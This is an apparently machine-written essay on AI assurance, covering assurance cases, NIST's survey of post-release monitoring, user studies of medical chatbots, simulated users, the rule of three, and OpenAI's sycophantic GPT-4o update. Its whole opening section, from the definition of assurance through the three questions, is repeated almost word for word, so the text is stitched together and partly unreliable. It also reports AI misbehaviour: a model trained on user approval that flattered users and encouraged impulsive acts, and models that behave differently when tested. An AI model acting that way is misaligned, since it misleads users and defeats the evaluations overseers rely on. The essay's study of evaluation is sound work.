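# Evidence from Human-System Interaction in AI Assurance

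## What AI assurance is and where evidence from use fits

AI assurance is the work of gathering, assessing and communicating evidence that an AI system meets stated claims about its safety or performance. The term comes from accountancy and has spread to cyber security and quality management, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*. Developers assure the systems they build, organisations assure the systems they buy and run, and outside firms provide assurance for both. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the UK market at more than 524 companies in 2024. Independent third parties made up a fairly small part of that market.

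Nobody can show that a system carries no risk at all, so definitions of assurance tend to aim at "enough" confidence. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, define it as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. They add two conditions: the system must stay within its defined scope, and the confidence must hold for the system's whole life. (In British usage assurance is the activity. For Kapusta and colleagues it is the grounds that the activity produces. Little hangs on the difference.)

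### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a clinic buys a tool that drafts hospital referral letters from a doctor's notes. The clinic wants to be able to claim that no more than one letter in 1,000 goes out with a wrong drug dose.

The argument gives the reasons to believe the claim. Here it has two steps: the tool seldom writes a wrong dose, and a doctor reads every draft and corrects the wrong ones before sending.

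The evidence is whatever supports those steps. Suppose the developer ran the tool on old consultation notes and found a wrong dose in one draft out of 100. The share of letters that leave the clinic with a wrong dose is then 1/100 multiplied by the share of errors that doctors miss. The claim holds only if doctors catch at least nine errors in ten. If they catch only half, five letters in 1,000 go out wrong, which is five times the limit, even though the tool performs as well as it did in the test. The developer's figure is sound evidence for the step about the tool, but it doesn't support the step about the doctors.

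An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the assumptions it rests on. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes how this notation ties claims about the system to test results, operational evidence and human oversight. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) notes that the UK's data protection regulator uses the same scheme of claims, arguments and evidence in its guidance on explaining AI.

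A real case breaks its main claim into many smaller ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other physical systems, includes human interaction and monitoring after deployment among the subclaims, along with model behaviour and cybersecurity. It also warns against pooling evidence without checking whether the pieces depend on each other. If the developer's test report and product sheet both give the one-in-100 figure, for example, the clinic could easily count them as two pieces of evidence when they are only one.

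### What testing and documentation contribute

Pre-deployment testing is any evaluation of a system before anyone uses it for real work. It includes benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), probing by experts who try to make the system fail, and trials with users. Its great advantage is that testers control the conditions, so they can put the same 500 notes through two versions of the letter tool and compare them, or try dangerous inputs without putting a patient at risk. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) lists factual errors, harmful stereotypes and weaker performance in some languages among the problems such tests can detect. It calls the tests "critical, but insufficient", because whether an error harms anyone depends on who uses the system, for what and under which circumstances.

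Documentation means written accounts of a system. It includes risk assessments, instructions for use, and model cards and system cards, in which a developer summarizes what a model or product is for and how it scored. These documents record what test results don't, such as the developer's intended purpose, the failures it foresaw and the precautions it expects users to take. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) found that most methods of risk and impact assessment share five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning mitigations, planning how to monitor them, and communicating the results. The institute points out that identifying a risk does not by itself avoid it. Some assessments are long, such as Canada's mandatory one for public bodies, which has 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. Assessors tend to do this work before a system is in use, whereas audits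 usually come afterwards.

The developer's instructions for use may well state that a doctor must check each draft, so the clinic knows the developer is relying on that check. The clinic has to find out for itself whether doctors do it at six in the evening with nine letters still to send.

### Live use, and three questions to ask about it

Live use means real people using a system for their own purposes, with real consequences. Human-system interaction covers what those people ask the system, how they interpret its answers, whether they accept, edit or ignore them, and how their habits change over months. Interaction evidence is evidence about what people and an AI system do together, rather than what the system does alone.

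It helps to keep three questions apart.

- Does the model answer well?
- Does the person with the model do well?
- Does the organisation using it do well?

A good answer to one of these does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a small illustration. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested with fixed prompts, with people attacking them, and with "field testers" who used them for ordinary tasks. In example results that NIST (2025) published, a meal planner got a risk score of 6.30 out of 10 on the fixed prompts and 2.80 with field testers. An application meant to discuss television series without spoilers scored lower on the fixed prompts (2.29) than with field testers (4.29).

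I would not conclude more than that from these numbers. The field testers asked different questions from the fixed prompts, which could account for much of the gap, and their scores mix expert annotation with the testers' own opinions.

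## What AI assurance is and where evidence from use fits

AI assurance is the work of gathering, assessing and communicating evidence that an AI system meets stated claims about its safety or performance. The term comes from accountancy and has spread to cyber security and quality management, according to the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance*. Developers assure the systems they build, organisations that buy those systems assure the ones they run, and outside firms do it for either. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that the UK market had more than 524 companies in 2024, and that independent third parties were a fairly small part of it.

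Nobody can show that a system carries no risk at all, so the aim is enough confidence rather than certainty. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written for the US Department of Defense, define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. The confidence has to hold for the system's whole life, but only while the system stays within its defined scope. (The UK guide uses the word for the activity, Kapusta and colleagues for the grounds that the activity produces. Little hangs on the difference.)

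### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a clinic buys a tool that drafts hospital referral letters from a doctor's notes. The clinic wants to be able to claim that no more than one letter in 1,000 goes out with a wrong drug dose.

The argument gives the reasons for believing the claim. Here it has two steps: the tool seldom writes a wrong dose, and a doctor reads every draft and corrects the wrong ones before sending them.

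The evidence is whatever supports those steps. Suppose the developer ran the tool on old consultation notes and found a wrong dose in one draft out of 100. The rate of letters leaving the clinic with a wrong dose is 1/100 multiplied by the share of errors that doctors miss. To meet the claim, doctors have to catch at least nine errors in ten. If they catch only half, five letters in 1,000 go out wrong, which is five times the limit, even though the tool performed as well as it did in the test. The developer's figure is sound evidence for the step about the tool, but it doesn't support the step about the doctors.

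An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. Engineers often draw it as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes how this notation ties claims about the system to test results, operational evidence and human oversight. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) notes that the UK's data protection regulator uses the same scheme of claims, arguments and evidence in its guidance on explaining AI.

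A real case breaks its main claim into many smaller ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes human interaction and monitoring after deployment among these subclaims, alongside model behaviour and cybersecurity. It also cautions against pooling evidence without checking whether the pieces depend on each other. For example, if the developer's test report and product sheet both give the one-in-100 figure, the clinic could easily mistake them for two independent pieces of evidence.

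### What testing and documentation contribute

Pre-deployment testing is any evaluation of a system before anyone uses it for real work. It includes benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), attempts by experts to make the system fail, and trials with users. Its great advantage is control, because a tester can put the same 500 notes through two versions of the letter tool and compare them, or try dangerous inputs without risk to a patient. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) lists factual errors, harmful stereotypes and weaker performance in some languages among the problems that tests of a system's capabilities can detect. It calls such tests "critical, but insufficient", because whether an error harms anyone depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances.

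Documentation means written accounts of a system: model cards and system cards (a developer's summary of what a model or product is for and how it scored), risk assessments, and instructions for use. They record information that test results don't contain, such as the developer's intended purpose, the failures it foresaw and the precautions it expects users to take. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) found that methods of risk and impact assessment share most or all of five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning mitigations, planning how to monitor them, and communicating the results. Some assessments are long, such as Canada's mandatory one for public bodies, which has 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation. Assessors tend to do this work before a system is in use, whereas audits usually come afterwards. The institute points out that identifying a risk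 is not enough to avoid it.

In the clinic's case, the instructions for use may well require a doctor to check each draft. The clinic then knows that the developer is relying on these checks, but it has to find out for itself whether the doctors do them at six in the evening with nine letters still to send.

### Live use, and three questions to ask about it

Live use is when real people use a system for their own purposes, with real consequences. Human-system interaction consists of what those people ask the system, how they interpret its answers, whether they accept, edit or ignore them, and how their habits change over months. Interaction evidence is evidence about what people and an AI system do together, rather than what the system does alone.

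It helps to keep three questions apart:

- Does the model answer well?
- Does the person with the model do well?
- Does the organisation using it do well?

Different ways of testing an application can give different results, as a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrates on a small scale. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe how five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested with fixed prompts, with people attacking them, and with "field testers" who used them for ordinary tasks. In example results published by NIST (2025), a meal planner got a risk score of 6.30 out of 10 on the fixed prompts but 2.80 with field testers, while an application that discusses television series without spoilers got 2.29 on fixed prompts and 4.29 with field testers. These numbers are weak evidence because the field testers asked different questions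 from the fixed prompts, which could account for much of the gap, and their scores mix expert annotation with the testers' own opinions. The pilot also did not observe live use. The testers planned a meal because the instructions asked them to, then answered a questionnaire about how likely they were to cook it.

The contrast is sharper in software development. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) looks back on an experiment by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Experienced open-source developers were 20% slower at their tasks when they used the AI tools of early 2025, even though those tools could already write working code. The figure is long out of date. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 but considers the new data unreliable, mainly because more and more developers declined to take part in a study that would make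 them work without AI.

A newer design avoids the problem by giving everyone a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. That is a measurement of people with models, though on one task and with no group working unaided. Official guidance on such studies is at the draft stage: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI, and "uplift" is the gain people get from having it.)

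The question about the organisation is wider still, because the clinic might send out more errors than before even if every doctor wrote better letters with the tool. This could happen if the manager saw how well things were going and stopped paying a pharmacist to check the letters. At a workshop in June 2024, Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology urged attention to this interplay of human, organisational and technical factors, according to the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation* similarly divides evaluation into capability, human interaction and systemic impact. Its systemic layer covers whole economies and public trust in the media as well as care in a single clinic.

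### Where the evidence comes from

Interaction evidence has five main sources. An interaction log is a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs and user actions, so the clinic's log would show whether a doctor accepted a draft, changed it or threw it away. Conversation analysis means reading or automatically sorting large numbers of exchanges to learn what people use a system for and how often a given problem occurs. In observation, a researcher watches people at work and often interviews them afterwards. User reports are the complaints, corrections and accounts of incidents that people send in unprompted. In an experiment, an investigator changes one thing, such as which doctors have the tool, and compares the results.

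No single source of evidence would settle whether the clinic's claim is true. A log can record that a doctor sent a draft unchanged after eight seconds, but only someone in the room could notice that she had checked the dose on another screen.

All this evidence belongs in the assurance case both before and after release. In the scheme of Kapusta and colleagues, an organisation prepares for assurance, establishes it, and then has to maintain it for as long as the system runs. Maintaining it involves monitoring the system, collecting feedback from operators, and reassessing at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. An assurance case that was sound in the first year no longer holds if the clinic's doctors grow careless in the second.

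### What practitioners told NIST

The fullest official survey of monitoring after release is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), published in March 2026. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) combined a literature review with three online workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts, and 157 members of a NIST consortium, respectively. The stated total is "over 250", but these figures add up to 216. The review began with 23 papers and grew to 87 as the team followed citations and took suggestions from attendees, with a cutoff of June 2025. Reviewers then sorted workshop comments and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring.

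| Category | What it measures | A difficulty that practitioners or papers raised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Detecting gradual decline in performance |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Logs scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Human-system interactions | Finding out what users intend |
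| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the model |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Keeping up with changing policy |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Choosing metrics for benefit |

Interaction evidence falls under the human factors category. The category's guiding question is whether the system is transparent to humans and of high quality. This is oddly narrow, since a transparent, high-quality system can still leave its users worse off. One of the category's sample comments is broader, and concerns "joint human-AI performance" over time.

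Rao and colleagues list five gaps under this heading. Too little research has been done on feedback loops between people and AI systems. Usage monitoring gives a poor view of what users intend or how they perceive the system. For example, Anthropic's Clio, a tool for summarising patterns across conversations, cannot establish for certain why someone made a request. Little is known about how people behave with these systems, including how their behaviour changes as they get used to them. Organisations often do not know who their users are, and one attendee remarked that it "changes the stakes" if they turn out to be children or doctors. Practitioners also make too little use of telemetry, the usage data that software sends back automatically. Rao and colleagues add that the effort of collecting feedback is a practical barrier. Attendees expected users to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the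 unhappy ones to answer.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and had a wider range of challenges than the other categories. Rao and colleagues suggest that this "could signal that human-factors monitoring is relatively underexplored". They are right to be tentative. Human factors has six entries in their list of challenges, but functionality has five, and security has only one partly because they moved incident reporting to a separate list. The workshop share counts individual comments, while the literature share counts papers with at least one relevant excerpt, so the two are not directly comparable. A search for papers on monitoring AI could also easily miss decades of work on how pilots and nurses use automated equipment. Rao and colleagues acknowledge, citing another paper, that relevant research may exist under a different framing.

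The inference is plausible but weakly supported. The five gaps are more useful because they show what practitioners find missing. Rao and colleagues present their document as a record of challenges and expert views. They did not test any monitoring methods, so a clinic choosing between surveying its doctors and analyzing its logs will find reasons to worry about both, but no data on which catches more wrong doses.

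## What tests before release cannot show

A test before release can miss a risk for several reasons, and running more tests of the same kind helps with only some of them. The test may involve people who differ from the system's eventual users, or no people. Most tests last minutes or hours, which is too short to show how users' habits change over months. Some failures are so rare that an affordable test will probably never produce one. Tests also leave out the workplace, with its interruptions and backlogs. Testers may measure something other than the harm that matters. Some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real work.

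### A good model with an ordinary user

The strongest evidence that users matter comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured how well members of the public make medical decisions with a chatbot's help. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action from a list of five: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice.

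The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four arms. People in three of the arms were given a chatbot, which was OpenAI's GPT-4o (340 people), Meta's Llama 3 (343) or Cohere's Command R+ (314), which searches the web before it answers. The 301 people in the control arm could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person did up to two scenarios, and each arm produced 600 answers.

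Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios to the models without a person in between, so readers can trace the loss step by step.

| Cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, with the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

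The models alone averaged 94.9%. About 26 points were lost in conversations where the model never mentioned a relevant condition. At least another 34 points were lost between the model's suggestions and the participant's answer.

Incomplete information accounts for part of the loss in conversation. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out facts that the model needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words, though only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. The model sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

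The later loss is harder to explain. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were right, so they did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favours longer lists, and participants wrote short ones. But the control group was scored the same way, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots.

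The gap was smaller for choosing a course of action, which matters more to a patient. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The results for people with chatbots did not differ statistically significantly from those of the control group.

Bean and colleagues also examined whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, and compared each model's score with the results of the people who used it. The models scored higher than their users at naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario. A developer could have subtracted a steady gap from the benchmark score to get a fair estimate of user results, but the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the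 benchmark while its users scored below 20%.

The participants were each paid £2.25 to act out medical scenarios. A person with a real headache might describe it better, having felt it, or might be too frightened to type clearly. The scenarios also covered only common conditions. The experiment is still useful evidence on whether benchmark scores carry over to users, but these limits make its exact percentages a poor guide to live use.

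### Newer models

The data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best. No one seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models and members of the public. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but said it was unclear whether users would benefit.

The benchmark *Hx2Dx* (November 2026) compares how well models diagnose a written case with how well they do when they must gather the facts in conversation. GPT Luna 6 got 83.9% of the written cases right but only 47.4% of the conversational ones. When it worked from the transcripts of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer among the models, its score rose to 56.3%. GPT Luna 6 had therefore missed facts that a better interviewer could get, and even the best interviewer missed a good deal.

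Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that most tests of medical language models begin after someone has already done the hardest part, turning a vague complaint into a clear case. They wrote four scripts that open the way a patient might. In one, the patient complains of "throwing up" and blames food poisoning, and only later mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin dose. In July 2026 they ran each script once on each of three models meant to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 runs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The exception was the chest pain script, because chest pain sounds alarming from the start. The demonstration was small and used scripted patients.

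*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial with real users, which Google's health app offered to 5,960 US adults. The trial compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two versions of an agent designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive. But every group used a chatbot, and participants judged their own readiness right after the conversation, so the trial can't show whether they understood their condition better than people who used a search engine.

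The newer evidence suggests that models still have trouble getting the facts from patients. There is very little evidence on whether people are now better at using the advice they get.

### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so developers often test with simulated users, language models playing the part of a person. Bean and colleagues also tried this, using GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. They also varied much less than the real participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. The simulated results only weakly predicted which course of action real people would choose, and did not predict which conditions they would name.

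*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examined the same substitution in customer service. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent talks to a shop's customer and changes records in the shop's database, for example to exchange a keyboard. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state and the customer has received the information the task calls for. A language model normally plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues gave that role to people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and kept GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

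To choose the tasks, they first ran the benchmark five times with a simulated customer and sorted tasks by how many of the five runs succeeded. This gives six levels of difficulty, from 0% to 100%, and they took three tasks from each. They then measured how far the simulated success rates were from the human ones with an expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the success rate with simulated users at that level, and wᵢ is the share of all human attempts made at that level. The vertical bars keep overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out. If the simulated users predicted human results perfectly, the error would be 0.

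The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% of the time with US participants on the same tasks. These averages are close, so a developer who compared only them would overestimate the simulation's accuracy. The calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

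Part of that 15.1 is probably an artefact of the sorting. With only five runs per task, luck puts some tasks in the wrong level. For example, a task that the agent completes one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing all five runs and landing in the 0% level. Even a perfect simulation would therefore show some error at the extremes. But sorting errors can't easily explain differences between groups of participants, because all the groups did tasks from the same pool with the same difficulty labels.

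The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation was also less well calibrated for the second group, with an error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7. The dialect gap was statistically significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over it reached almost 19 points, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers kept only white speakers of the standard dialect and Black speakers of the other, so they can't fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

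Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people to see who had caused each failure. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated users, but only 24.5% of those with people. People caused 62.2% of the failures in their own conversations by misunderstanding something or leaving it out. A team that studied only simulated failures could therefore spend its time fixing the wrong problems. The 62.2% figure may be too high for real customers, because the participants were following an instruction sheet that they could misread, whereas real customers already know which keyboard they want.

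The pattern also appears with an agent other than GPT-4o. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people, 31 simulators and GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. They gave all their details at the start, stayed polite and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Short messages made up 29% of what people wrote, but only 1% of what GPT-4o wrote when it played the customer. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

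### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of all the other times. The chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tests without a failure, p might be zero, or it might just be small enough for a clean run to be unsurprising. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains is the solution of

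(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Drug safety specialists use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

If a system has no failures in 10,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true number could be much lower, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000. Lowering the bound to 100 failures in 100 million uses would require three million tests without a failure.

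The clinic with the letter-writing tool has an easier claim to support, that no more than one letter in 1,000 goes out with a wrong dose. It would still need 3,000 letters in a row without a wrong dose, and someone would have to check each one after the doctor had finished with it.

All of this assumes that each test is like a random draw from what people will later do with the system. Test sets seldom meet that condition. If the 10,000 tests are 500 questions in 20 wordings each, they may provide little more evidence than 500 tests, which would put the bound at 0.6%. If only 200 of them are in Portuguese, the bound for Portuguese speakers is 1.5%. If the tests omit a kind of request, they provide no bound on failures with it. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 comparison of GPT-5.5 and two other models on questions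 about breathing problems, appropriately limits its conclusions to the prompts, settings, interfaces and period of the test.

The rule also assumes that graders would have noticed any failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked whenever a trial reports no harm. If graders catch only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles, to 0.06% in the example. The independence assumption does not hold for people who want the system to fail, because they keep trying until they find a request that works and then reuse it.

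### Months of use and a place of work

Running more single-reply tests before release would not reveal a harm that takes three months to develop. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, give the example of a student who talks to an AI companion every day. Each reply could pass a safety check while the student slowly becomes dependent on the companion and lets it shape more and more decisions. They also describe how small biases can add up over many conversations, and how a warm tone that is harmless once can lead to an unhealthy attachment over months. They argue that single-reply tests must miss such harms, but they do not estimate how common the harms are.

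The letter tool could have the same problem, less dramatically. It writes a wrong dose in one draft out of 100. If doctors catch 95% of these errors in the first month, when the tool is new and they read carefully, 0.5 letters in 1,000 go out with a wrong dose and the clinic meets its claim. If they catch only 85% after six months and hundreds of good drafts, the rate rises to 1.5 in 1,000 and the claim is false, even though a two-week trial would have supported it.

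People can also adapt in useful ways. Doctors may learn that the tool often confuses two drugs and check those lines first, and patients may learn what information to give a chatbot. Bean and colleagues gave people at most two scenarios, too few to show much learning. Data over longer periods exist for systems already in use. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, some of which go back to December 2022. Histories like these don't exist for a product before its release.

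Most tests leave out the workplace because it is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A tester can hire doctors and give them drafts to check, but it is much harder to recreate a ringing phone, a waiting room running 40 minutes late, and a records system that shows the patient's old prescription on another screen. Instructions for use can require a careful check, but they are not proof that anyone does one. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out the urgency and stress of being ill. Ibrahim and colleagues make the broader point that controlled studies of individuals can miss changes in how institutions and professions work.

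### Measuring the wrong thing

A test with enough of the right users can still fail because of what it measures. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached the correct diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but passed the full assessment, which also checks whether the model asked the necessary questions and took the necessary clinical steps, in only 29.4%. Across 31 models, the averages were 73.6% and 13.4%, respectively. A developer who reported only the diagnosis results would give a true but very incomplete account of a model's performance.

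Automatic scores can also differ from the judgments of the people they are meant to stand in for. In the τ-bench experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants said that 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. The participants were not always right, since a customer can't see whether the database is correct. But the benchmark gives a completed refund the same score whether the conversation was easy or infuriating.

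The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about how the update got through testing before release.

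Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of real users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but its release process had no test for it. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of a few testers' impressions, and it decided to release it.

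The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's A/B test of the update involved plenty of real people, but it measured their approval, through signals such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use. People tend to approve of flattery. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards that it used to train this version, and believes that these ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. Because the training had already pushed the model towards answers that users liked, a test showing that users liked them gave OpenAI much less independent support than it seemed to.

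Expert testers had noticed something wrong before launch, and OpenAI says it should have paid closer attention. It might have stopped the update if it had weighed its existing evidence better. Since then, it has promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B results look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an early testing phase in which volunteers try some models and give direct feedback.

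### The case for testing with people before release

None of this evidence justifies releasing a system and waiting to see what happens. Bean and colleagues conclude from their results that developers and regulators should make testing with human users a foundation for judging these systems before any release in healthcare. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise call for interactive evaluations, which follow a whole exchange between a person and a model and measure its effect on the person.

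Such tests are affordable. Bean and colleagues paid their 1,298 participants about £2,900 in total. The doctors' time, the software and the analysis cost more, but a company that can afford to train a medical chatbot can afford this too. The company would have learned before launch that users were getting much less information from the chatbot than it contained. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that "people struggle to get useful advice from it".

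Simulated users are still useful if they are checked against people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many versions of an agent in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every area. If the versions rank differently with people, the simulation was a poor guide. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) presents its interactive benchmark as a simulation step of this kind, to be used before expensive human studies. In the same study, resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient as the models on 60 difficult cases. The physicians got 48% right and the models, which included GPT-4o, about 27%. The physicians' results were needed to tell whether the models' score reflected weak models or impossible cases.

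Early testing can also lead to quick repairs. When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction to ask the most important questions first, runs that opened with home-care advice fell from 9 of 12 to none. The models still did not reliably ask for the decisive facts.

Testers can find some dangerous failures without involving users. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes how outside researchers then gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. For some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within a day or so, it advised seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers chose cases across the whole range of urgency, so 960 answers were enough to expose a problem that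 might take far longer to find in a random sample of everyday questions. The 52% doesn't measure how often real users get such advice. Because the test used only written cases, OpenAI could have run it before the launch.

Interactive testing narrows the gap between test users and real ones, and lets developers measure how a system affects the person using it. It is much less useful for detecting rare failures, because by the rule of three even a study with 1,298 people is too small to rule them out. A half-hour session also can't show what people do after six months, or on a busy evening at the clinic. Developers can only study these things in live use, preferably with few users at first.

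How long a fault can wait to be found in use depends on the harm it could do. If the letter tool's drafts are too wordy, the clinic can find out from its doctors' complaints and lose only time. If the tool sometimes writes milligrams for micrograms, a patient could get a thousand times the intended dose before anyone reports it. Harms that severe call for testing the tool before release on the riskiest drugs and the most confusing notes, and for a second safeguard in case the tests miss something. The same goes for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which OpenAI checks for before it releases its most advanced models. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot in a day, but withdrawing a model would not take back dangerous instructions that someone had already copied.

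## Turning documented assumptions into claims that use can check

When tests before release leave a question open, developers and buyers usually write down an assumption. Suppose a group of clinics buys an assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages for a nurse to review before they are sent. The clinics' risk assessment includes the assumption that "a nurse checks every reply".

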